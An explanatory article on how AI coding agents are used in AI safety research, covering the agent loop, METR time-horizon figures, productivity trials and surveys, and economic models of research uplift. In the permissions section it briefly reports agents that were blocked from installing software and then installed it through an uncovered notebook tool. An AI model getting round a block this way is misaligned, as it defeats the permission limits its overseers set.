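# AI coding assistants and agents in day-to-day AI safety research engineering

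## What coding agents do in a safety experiment, and how this changed from 2024 to 2026

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it is experimental. Researchers test how language models behave, retrain them in small ways, or examine their internal computations, and they do nearly all of this in code. The people who write that code and run the experiments are often called research engineers, though on small teams they also choose the research questions. Between 2024 and 2026, they had language models do a growing share of the coding, sometimes using the same models they were studying.

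A coding assistant suggests or writes code, while a person runs the code and decides each step. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code, run commands and act on the output. Many products now offer both.

### A typical experiment

Safety teams run many variants of one experiment, in which they measure how often each of two models complies with harmful requests. The models might be an old and a new version of the same chatbot.

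The experiment starts with a prompt set, a list of requests that a well-behaved model should refuse. Suppose it has 300 prompts, which is a realistic size. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), a guide by a safety researcher at Anthropic, advised cutting slow test sets to 1,000 examples or even 300. Sending each prompt to both models takes 600 model calls. A grader, which is code or a model that scores outputs, then gives each reply a 1 for compliance or a 0 for refusal. The last steps are computing some statistics and plotting the results.

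The statistics are easy to get wrong. Say model A complied with 60 of the 300 requests (20%) and model B with 45 (15%). If the analyst treats the two sets of replies as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/300 + 0.15 × 0.85/300), or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 5-point gap then runs from about −1 to 11, so there may be no difference at all. Because both models answered the same prompts, it is better to take the difference in score on each prompt and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √300. If only A complied on 27 prompts and only B on 12, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points and the interval runs from 1 to 9. The two formulas lead to different conclusions from the same data, and neither would raise an error in the code, so somebody has to choose the right one.

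An assistant and an agent divide up this work with the researcher quite differently:

| Part | Coding assistant | Coding agent | Left to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | Writes code to load a chosen file | Finds, filters and samples the prompts | Which requests count as harmful |
| Model calls | Drafts the script; a person runs it | Writes, runs and restarts the script | Which models and settings to compare |
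| Grader | Drafts the grading instructions | Builds the grader and scores every reply | What counts as complying |
| Statistics | Writes a function on request | Picks a method and computes the rates | Whether the method fits the design |
| Plot | Writes the plotting code | Produces the figure and a written report | What the figure supports |

The division is less clear in the last column, because an agent with no instructions on these points will usually decide them itself and continue.

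*My week using Claude Code*, by the protein modelling researcher haewonc, describes a routine similar to that of a safety experiment. It has five steps: having an idea, implementing it, writing code to run experiments, writing code to analyse the results, and looking at the results. The agent took over the middle three, which used to take most of the time. When haewonc asked it for research ideas, such as a better architecture, it never produced a good one. This was one user's experience with 2025 models, so the finding about ideas may well have become outdated faster than the finding about coding.

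### How the loop works

In *164 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, software developer Willison (2026) defines coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code and tools then run or test it in a loop. In the running example, the researcher instructs the agent to send a set of prompts to both models, grade the replies, and report the two compliance rates with a 95% interval. The program around the model sends it this instruction and a list of actions it may request. The model's first output is a request to list the files in the repository. The program lists them, adds the list to the session text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

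Every later step has the same form. The model requests the contents of an old script, then an edit to it, then a trial run on five prompts. The trial fails, the error message is added to the text like everything else, and the model's next output is a fix. After the full run, the model requests the scores, writes the plotting code, and ends with a report instead of another request. The transcript is the record of all these messages, commands, outputs and edits.

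Unlike a chatbot that only writes scripts, a coding agent can run code and read the result. When experiment logs would not load for haewonc, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) wrote three different ways of loading them and asked to see what each one printed. It had to ask because the code was in a notebook. According to haewonc, with an ordinary script it would have run all three itself and kept the one that worked.

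One limit on the loop is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Six hundred long replies can fill a good part of it, so an agent will often read only a handful, along with a table of averages, and generalize from that handful in its report. When a session outgrows the window, the tool has to shorten or drop earlier material, and a new session starts with no memory of the last one except what somebody saved to a file. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes its own use of agents in *You and Your Research Agent* and names the lack of long-term memory as a crucial limitation. Its staff doubt that even the best file of standing instructions can make up for it.

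Permissions are the other limit. By default, most tools ask a person before they run a risky command. This gets tedious, and Claude Code has a setting with "dangerously" in its name that turns the requests off. When Willison tried a new remote-control mode in February 2026, that setting seemed to have no effect, and he had to approve every new action. Agents can also get around restrictions. Goodfire's staff saw agents try to install software from the command line, get blocked, and then install it through a separate notebook tool that the block did not cover.

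### From the chat window to several agents at once

*AI-assisted coding*, The Transmitter's guide for scientists, dates the start of the change to GitHub Copilot in 2022, which completed code as the programmer typed, and to GPT-4 in early 2023. In 2024, programmers still got help mainly from autocompletion in the editor or from a chat window in the browser, copying code back and forth themselves.

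Perez's guide from February 2024 shows how safety researchers thought about speed at the time. When judging a collaborator, he gave implementation speed 45% of the weight. For him, doing really well meant that two people could discuss an idea one day and know the next day whether it worked. Yet his list of tips includes no coding assistants, and language models appear in it only as the thing being studied. He recommends trying an idea by hand on 10 to 100 chat messages, then adding worked examples to the prompt, and leaving training for later. In the running example, a researcher would paste a few dozen harmful requests into a chat window before writing a script.

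The advice had changed by January 2025, when Hughes and Perez's *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* called code-assisting tools essential to their projects. They mainly recommended Cursor, an editor in which a programmer highlights a block of code and asks a model to rewrite it. Cursor also had some agent features, but the programmer still worked inside the files. Hughes and Perez also tried Devin, a $500-a-month agent that took on whole tasks in a repository. Devin got stuck on a code-style check because it had the wrong version of Python, but they still thought something like it would probably run automated research one day.

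During 2025 the work moved from the editor to the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. An agent there can run anything the programmer can, without anyone having the file open. *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025), a software developer's look back at the year, describes moving from Cursor to Claude Code and using it "almost entirely hands-off" by June. Haewonc switched more gradually, and better models mattered as much as better tools. GPT-4 had failed at the first step of a four-step analysis, which was grouping the results correctly. GPT-5 managed all four in a single chat, but copying files and outputs in and out was tedious, so haewonc switched to terminal agents.

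Many users date a sharp improvement in coding agents to the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, wrote in a February 2026 remark quoted by Willison that "coding agents basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". He credited better models that stay coherent over long tasks and keep going. He had been sceptical as late as October, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Paul Ford, a former software executive, dated the same change to November.

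These are only impressions, from people who mostly build software, and they disagree about which month the change came. Steady improvement can also feel like a jump to a user when the tool first finishes a job of the size they usually give it. Still, researchers reported something similar. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher whom Willison also quotes, used to test a new question by building something rough himself or asking a student to run a short experiment. By February 2026 he could get a first answer with almost no effort, using only Claude Code and a few days of GPU time.

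If an experiment needs no attention while it runs, a person can start another. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this way of working. The writer notes an idea in a lab channel, turns it into a concrete experiment and gives an agent the background. The agent runs the whole experiment on a rented cloud GPU while the writer does something else, then returns a report for the writer to review and edit. The writer keeps several of these loops going at once, each in its own copy of the repository so that the agents don't overwrite each other's files. The essay doesn't say whether the research concerns safety, but the routine would be the same for the two-model comparison.

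The writer also warns that constantly switching between sessions is "frazzling" and that reviewing the agents' work is now the biggest drain on time. In February 2026, Willison was running several agents and lost a whole feature because he couldn't remember where he had built it. It had been in a temporary folder that a reboot wiped, but Claude Code recovered it from the session logs.

### How long a task an agent can finish

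The best-known attempt to measure this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates it from the agent's results on a large set of mostly software tasks.

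*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on what it can do. The horizon is therefore too uncertain to show whether agents really jumped around December. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what those tasks could measure.

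METR has since added much longer tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. This figure is third-hand and should be treated as a rough estimate.

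The two-model comparison is about a day's work by Perez's standard of having an idea one day and an answer the next. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has even odds of completing it if the job resembles METR's tasks, but there is reason to doubt that research jobs do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, that real research is far messier than the benchmark and that agents manage much shorter pieces of it.

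According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. An agent that can run the evaluation in our running example overnight may therefore still be a poor choice to design the next one.

### Developer agents and experimenter agents

Goodfire's staff have an explanation for this unevenness. They separate developer agents from experimenter agents. A developer agent builds or fixes something, and its product is software that should last. An experimenter agent finds something out, and its product is a finished experiment with a valid conclusion. The same model can do either job, but Goodfire argues that most tools suit the first, for three reasons:

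- **Data.** Public code repositories, issue trackers and question forums hold far more examples of good software than anyone has of well-run experiments.
- **Demand.** More customers want a bug fixed or a feature added than want an experiment run.
- **Benchmarks.** The tests that define progress for agents are mostly software tests. SWE-bench, which Goodfire cites, asks agents to solve coding problems from real projects, and by Willison's count 231 of the 500 problems in its widely used "Verified" subset come from Django, a framework for building websites.

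A more basic difference is how the work can be checked. A developer agent can run the project's test suite and keep editing until everything passes. Automatic checks also help in training. Newsroom America's report attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. An experiment has no such test. In the running example, an agent can confirm that it has 600 replies and 600 scores, but it can't run a test to find out whether the grader applies the researcher's definition of compliance, or whether to accept "no difference" and stop.

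An agent can often add a feature knowing only the current state of the code, but to choose a sensible next experiment, it would also need to know what the team has already tried and why it gave up. That information tends to be in a chat thread or someone's memory.

Goodfire has an interest here, since it built an experimenter agent, Scribe, and released a version of the main tool behind it. Its evidence is a set of examples, with no count of failures. In one example, Scribe received a genomics model, some sample code and a vague request to find interesting features. It picked out a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA. Researchers had already published this feature, so the result is encouraging but easier to check than a new finding would be.

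The distinction fits what safety researchers say about their own code. Hughes and Perez separate quick exploratory work from longer projects that need proper engineering, and they say 75% of Perez's work is exploratory. Perez first tried many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, in a notebook of about 50 lines. Code like that only has to give the right answer once, and a developer agent's habits are little help with that.

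Goodfire points out that several agents building the same software feature waste effort and get in each other's way, whereas several agents working on the same research question can replicate each other's work. For example, three agents could each build the two-model comparison from scratch. If two of them put model A at 20% and the third puts it at 35%, the researcher knows to read the third agent's transcript first. If all three agree, that is some evidence that the result is right, but weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people, because copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

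## How much faster the coding gets: trials, surveys and transcripts

Having three agents build the same comparison makes sense only if each copy takes little of the researcher's time, and nobody has a good measurement of how much time agents save. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers took longer when they could use AI. In October 2026, Anthropic employees reported being about twelve times as productive with it. The tools improved a great deal in between, but the methods were also very different, since the first result comes from a trial and the second from self-reports.

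The estimates also come in different units. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 48 minutes with AI, the completion time has changed by −20% (a minus sign means faster), and the person works 60/48 = 1.25 times as fast. Someone who gets 50% more done in the same time works 1.5 times as fast, and someone who works three times as fast spends 67% less time on each task.

### A randomized trial with early-2025 tools

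*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial with 16 software developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on fixes that reviewers asked for.

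It matters that the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the project) and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise all of these without anyone getting more done, for example by writing wordier code or by splitting one change into two. METR fixed the tasks in advance and measured the time:

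S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At that rate, a one-hour task takes about 71 minutes with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, so METR corrected for that using the developers' own forecasts.

The developers hadn't noticed the slowdown. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI but had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without.

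METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output, reviewing it, and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, developers who already knew their code very well, very large projects (over a million lines on average), unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. With only 16 developers, they couldn't tell how much each factor contributed.

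The best-known objection is that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Willison points out that 56% of them had never used it, and he thinks the trial mainly caught people partway up a steep learning curve. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more practice than this, and that over 90% of the developers had used language models before. He added that developers with a lot of AI practice may get worse at working without it, so a trial would show a bigger speedup even though their work with AI was no better. He conceded that some skills might only come after hundreds of hours, which the trial couldn't test.

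A safety researcher's code is often smaller and newer than these projects, and less strictly reviewed. Perez's notebook, for example, had 50 lines and no strict reviewers. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small, new projects. The slowdown is more relevant to a training codebase or evaluation framework that a team has maintained for years.

### The follow-up, and the tasks it missed

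Fewer developers were willing to work without AI by the time METR ran its second trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on that trial, which started in August 2025 and used the same coin-flip design. It covered 57 open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. Completion time changed by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the 10 developers who had been in the first trial, and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new recruits. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

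METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers held back some tasks. In its surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had done this because they didn't want to risk having to do the tasks without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, which is 47% less. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, both totals are 18 hours and the trial finds no effect.

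Some developers also stayed out of the study, which removed people with especially high hopes for AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Agents also made it unclear how much time to record for a task. A developer might spend ten minutes on one task and work on something unrelated for the 50 minutes the agent ran, so the record for the first task could show either ten minutes or an hour. The first trial had less of this problem because people using Cursor in early 2025 mostly sat and watched while it worked.

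METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound, but it calls them very weak evidence for the size of the change. The explanation from the first trial suggests that AI should have helped the new recruits more, because they worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Their estimated speedup was instead the smaller of the two, though the intervals overlap so much that this may be chance.

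METR has no easy fix. It could assign each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, so that nobody could hold back individual tasks, but then even fewer people would agree to take part. It could also give everyone the same set tasks, but the study would then no longer measure people's real work.

### Time savings estimated from transcripts

Amy Deng at METR estimated time savings from transcripts, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026 to calculate a time savings factor for each person on each day. The factor is the estimated time the work would have taken without AI, divided by the time the person spent on it with AI.

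Deng measured the time with AI by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents the person was using. For the time without AI, one language model condensed each transcript and a second, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, as did time spent setting up the agents.

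Suppose a researcher has an agent build the two-model comparison and types messages in six different ten-minute windows, which count as one hour of the researcher's time. If the judge estimates that the work would have taken five hours unaided, the factor is 5. If a second agent does another three hours' worth of work in the same six windows, the factor rises to 8.

The seven people's average daily factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, with a median of 3.9. Allowing for day-to-day variation, Deng gives the range as about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest average also ran the most agents at once, 2.3 on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the other six. He sometimes ran more than ten terminal sessions at once, and he wrote detailed plans in advance so an agent could work for one to three hours while he started others.

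Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates, most of them by staff looking at their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually longer. That is accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from 10, but not 3 from 5. When several staff members estimated their own factor for a few days, all their estimates were lower than the judge's.

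Deng therefore treats the factor as a soft upper bound on how much more productive these people were. Besides the judge's generous estimates, another reason is that people don't use Claude Code for everything. In Deng's example, someone codes with it for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends the other four in meetings. The day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5. The judge's estimates also assume a generalist engineer, but real staff mostly do work they specialize in, which they would finish by hand faster than a generalist would.

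A bigger distortion comes from work that nobody would have done by hand. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated hours. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". The highest factor in any transcript from the top user was 196, for a session in which the user typed two messages and an agent evaluated 23 knowledge-graph tools. The judge estimated that this work would have taken 785 minutes by hand, but probably nobody would have spent 13 hours on it without AI.

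The bound is not strict because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI, such as chat, where someone might save even more time. Deng thinks such larger savings are unlikely for these seven. The time measure also inflates the factor because someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds almost nothing to the recorded time. This could matter a lot for research, where much of the job is reading results carefully.

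Still, METR's technical staff do work that is closer to safety research engineering than the open-source developers' work is. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, listed no repeat of the exercise as of 16 November 2026.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adapted the method to software engineers at OpenAI. It had three models estimate how long each merged pull request in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI, and looked at 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The figure depends on which model makes the estimates, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest on the median pull request. Epoch treats its result as only an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have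 built less, or built something else.

### Speed and value

The Cadillac tasks show why a person can be much faster without being much more useful. METR tried to separate speed from usefulness in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Only 87 were software engineers, and the others included 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers.

For the speed question, respondents estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. Three other questions covered value uplift, which is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI. For one of them, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for value uplift were between 1.4 and 2.

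METR illustrates the gap with an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Similarly, suppose a safety researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, at the old speed, and 4 hours having an agent build an interactive page for browsing the 600 model replies. The page would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, which gives a speed factor of 156/40 = 3.9. But if the page is worth no more than whatever the researcher would otherwise have done in those 4 hours, AI hasn't increased the value of the week.

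A task can be useful even if people do it only because it now takes little time. The page, for example, might help somebody notice that the grader is scoring polite refusals as compliance. METR expected an even wider gap between speed and value than it found. Respondents may have answered the value questions with speed in mind, which would have narrowed the gap. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but didn't, which suggests that people found them hard to answer.

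The sample may also lean towards people with strong views on AI, because about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and METR reached others through X and its own contacts. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about the first trial made their answers more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit from AI. The last explanation would matter most for safety research, and the survey can't rule it out.

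### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, the largest published survey of people who build and study frontier models. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and estimated a productivity gain of 50%, compared with the 28% and 20% they recalled for a year earlier. 14% reported a gain of more than 100%.

They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples include dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work not worth doing by hand. Anthropic classed 8.6% of its Claude Code tasks as small repairs of this sort, which it calls "papercuts". If someone's output rises from 100 to 150 units and 59% of the new total involves Claude, then 27% of that 59% is about 24 units of extra work, nearly half of the 50-unit gain. This is a rough calculation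 because the survey didn't measure output or value in units, but it shows that extra tasks can make up a large share of a reported gain.

These averages are imprecise because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands, such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time", and the results depend on the number used to represent each band. Respondents also gave their names to an employer that sells the product, and had to remember how they had worked a year earlier. The questionnaire asked whether people did research or engineering, but the headline gain is a single average over both.

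Anthropic cites its own records as support for the 50% figure, since merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. Becker and colleagues avoided this kind of count because it can rise when people split their work into smaller pieces. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate total research output from Anthropic's later code counts, which requires further assumptions.

METR has continued to criticize Anthropic's ongoing staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and recalled how badly people had judged their own speed in its earlier research.

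The newest figures, dated 5 November 2026, are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

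METR could also see survey results by team, according to a list from the assessment reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Comparing safety teams with product teams might resolve much of the uncertainty about how much faster coding gets in safety work. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and neither account gives a figure for any safety team.

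### The figures on one scale

The table converts the main results to speed factors, where 1 means no change. The ranges for the trials are confidence intervals.

| Source | People | Period | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | 16 software developers | Feb–June 2025 | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, second trial | 10 returning software developers | From Aug 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
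| METR, second trial | 47 new software developers | From Aug 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Anthropic, survey | 132 engineers and researchers | Aug 2025 | 1.5 |
| METR, transcripts | 7 METR technical staff | Jan 2026 | 2.1 to 11.6 |
| METR, survey | 349 technical workers, over half in research or academia | Feb–Apr 2026 | 3 |
| The Indian Express, on Slack polls | Anthropic staff | Oct 2026 | About 12 |

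Both trials gave results near 1, and every figure from a survey or a judge is higher. Better tools must account for part of the difference, because the higher figures are mostly later. But no randomized trial covers the tools of 2026, and no row in the table covers only safety researchers.

The first trial is the only study METR knows of that has both a measurement and a self-report for the same people and tasks. The developers believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast but had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's median of 3 by 1.5 gives 2. There is no particular reason for the error to stay constant as the tools change, and METR says it is hard to determine how far surveys overestimate. A factor of 2 on the tasks people give to AI is still a more sensible planning figure for a research team than 3 or 12.

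### Writing, debugging and reviewing

None of these sources gives separate speed factors for writing and debugging code. Debugging was the most common use in Anthropic's survey, with 55% of respondents using Claude for it every day, compared with 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building new features.

In Anthropic's usage logs, new features rose from 14% to 37% of Claude Code transcripts between February and August 2025, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10%. Because these are shares, they don't show whether people debugged any less. Anthropic's pre-training team, which trains new models, used Claude Code for new features more than half the time, and much of that was running extra experiments. The Alignment & Safety team stood out for front-end work, often to visualize data, though this was only 7.5% of its use.

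For each type of task, Anthropic asked whether Claude had changed the time people spent on it and the amount they produced. The answers ranged from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so they can be used to rank tasks but not to calculate a speedup. In almost every category, people reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. Design and planning gained the least. Some people reported spending much more time on a task with Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up code they hadn't written and didn't fully understand.

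AI can both reduce debugging time and add to it. Whether an experimenter saves time overall probably depends on whether the bugs cause visible errors. An agent can often fix a crash from the error message alone, but someone has to read the code to find a wrong standard-error formula.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares 718 ordinary software companies that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the study found 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but no statistically significant increase in finished software. With more code to read, reviewing and merging a pull request took 49% longer, up from about 7 days to 10.5. A safety team with no formal review wouldn't see that delay, but fewer people would read its code.

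## How faster coding translates into faster research

Coding is only part of research, so a researcher who codes four times as fast gets less than four times as much research done. The overall gain depends on how well extra code can substitute for the other work. Suppose a safety researcher works eight hours a day and, before AI, spent four of them coding and four on other work, such as choosing prompts, reading model replies and talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding four times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. Depending on the assumptions, total output then rises to 1.6, 2 or 2.5 times its previous level.

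### One working day under three models

Output rises by a factor of 1.6 if code and other work must stay in fixed proportion, which economists call perfect complements. An extra script is then useless until someone has decided what counts as compliance and read the replies. The work that used to fill an eight-hour day now takes one hour of coding and four hours of everything else, so a day fits 8/5 = 1.6 times as much of it, or 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) in shares of the day. Even instant coding would only double output, because everything else would still take four hours.

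Output doubles under the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together:

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents are the shares of time that each kind of work took before AI. Extra code always raises output in this model, but each addition raises it by less than the last. The best plan is still to spend half the day on each kind of work, so the researcher produces four times as much code and the same amount of other work, and output doubles (4^0.5 = 2).

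The figure of 2.5 comes from METR's transcript study (2026), in which Deng added up the hours that a day of half coding and half meetings would have taken without AI. This method treats code that would take an hour to write by hand as worth an hour of any other work, however much code there already is, which makes extra code a full substitute for other work. If that were true, the figure would be 2.5 only for a researcher who had to attend the meetings, because one who could skip them would code all day and get four times as much done.

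These cases differ in the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is roughly the percentage by which people shift their mix of output towards code when the time needed to produce it falls by 1% relative to other work. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a general formula for the overall speedup of someone who divides their time as well as possible. If they spent half the day coding before AI, and AI makes coding four times faster, their overall speedup is (0.5 + 0.5 × 4^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

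| Elasticity σ | Hours coding, with AI | Hours on other work, with AI | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 1.6 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 | 4 | 2 times |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited (full substitutes) | 8 | 0 | 4 times |

At an elasticity of 2, output also rises 2.5 times, but here the researcher chooses to move most of the day into coding.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) explains why the true gain in value lies between 1.6 and 2.5 times, provided that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time sensibly. The tasks that filled the day before AI now go 1.6 times as fast, but this figure misses the benefit of switching to tasks that AI makes quick. The tasks that fill the day with AI would have taken 2.5 times as long without it, but this figure includes work that nobody would have chosen to do by hand.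 The bounds move apart as the speedup grows. In one of METR's examples, where AI makes half the work five times as fast, the bounds are 1.67 and 3.

The estimated gain also depends on when somebody measures the split between coding and other work. Suppose AI makes coding four times faster and the two kinds of work must stay in fixed proportion. If coding took half the day before AI, the researcher gets 1.6 times as much done. If coding takes half the day with AI, it must have taken 80% of the day before, and the gain is 2.5 times. A survey that asks people how much of their time they spend coding should therefore also ask about the time before they had AI.

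### From eight times the code to an estimate of research output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then climbed to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines and ignores quality.

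In July 2026, Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how an eightfold increase in code affects research. He estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total research output. An uplift of 2 is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

He starts with Cobb-Douglas. Let β be the share of time that went on coding before AI, M the factor by which code output has grown, and U the researcher uplift. He assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code. Code output then grows by M, other output stays the same, and

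U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa's value of 0.5 for β is roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. The result depends heavily on this choice. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, U would be exactly 2, and if they had spent 70%, it would be 4.3.

The elasticity of substitution matters much less, which is surprising after the example of the working day. There the hourly speedup was known, and the answer ranged from 1.6 to 4. Kwa knows the total amount of code instead, and that depends on both the hourly speedup and the hours people choose to spend coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move their time away from coding, so the speedup must be enormous to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough:

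| Elasticity σ | Implied hourly coding speedup | Share of time coding, with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If the known quantity had been an eightfold *hourly* speedup, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would have given uplifts of 2.2 and 4.5.

The cancellation is this close partly by luck. For elasticities near 1, the proportional change in U for each unit of σ is about

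β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, so M = e² ≈ 7.4. At M = 8 the bracket is only 0.08, so the whole expression is 0.02. If code output grew to 20 times the old level, the expression would be about 0.37, and the elasticity would matter a great deal.

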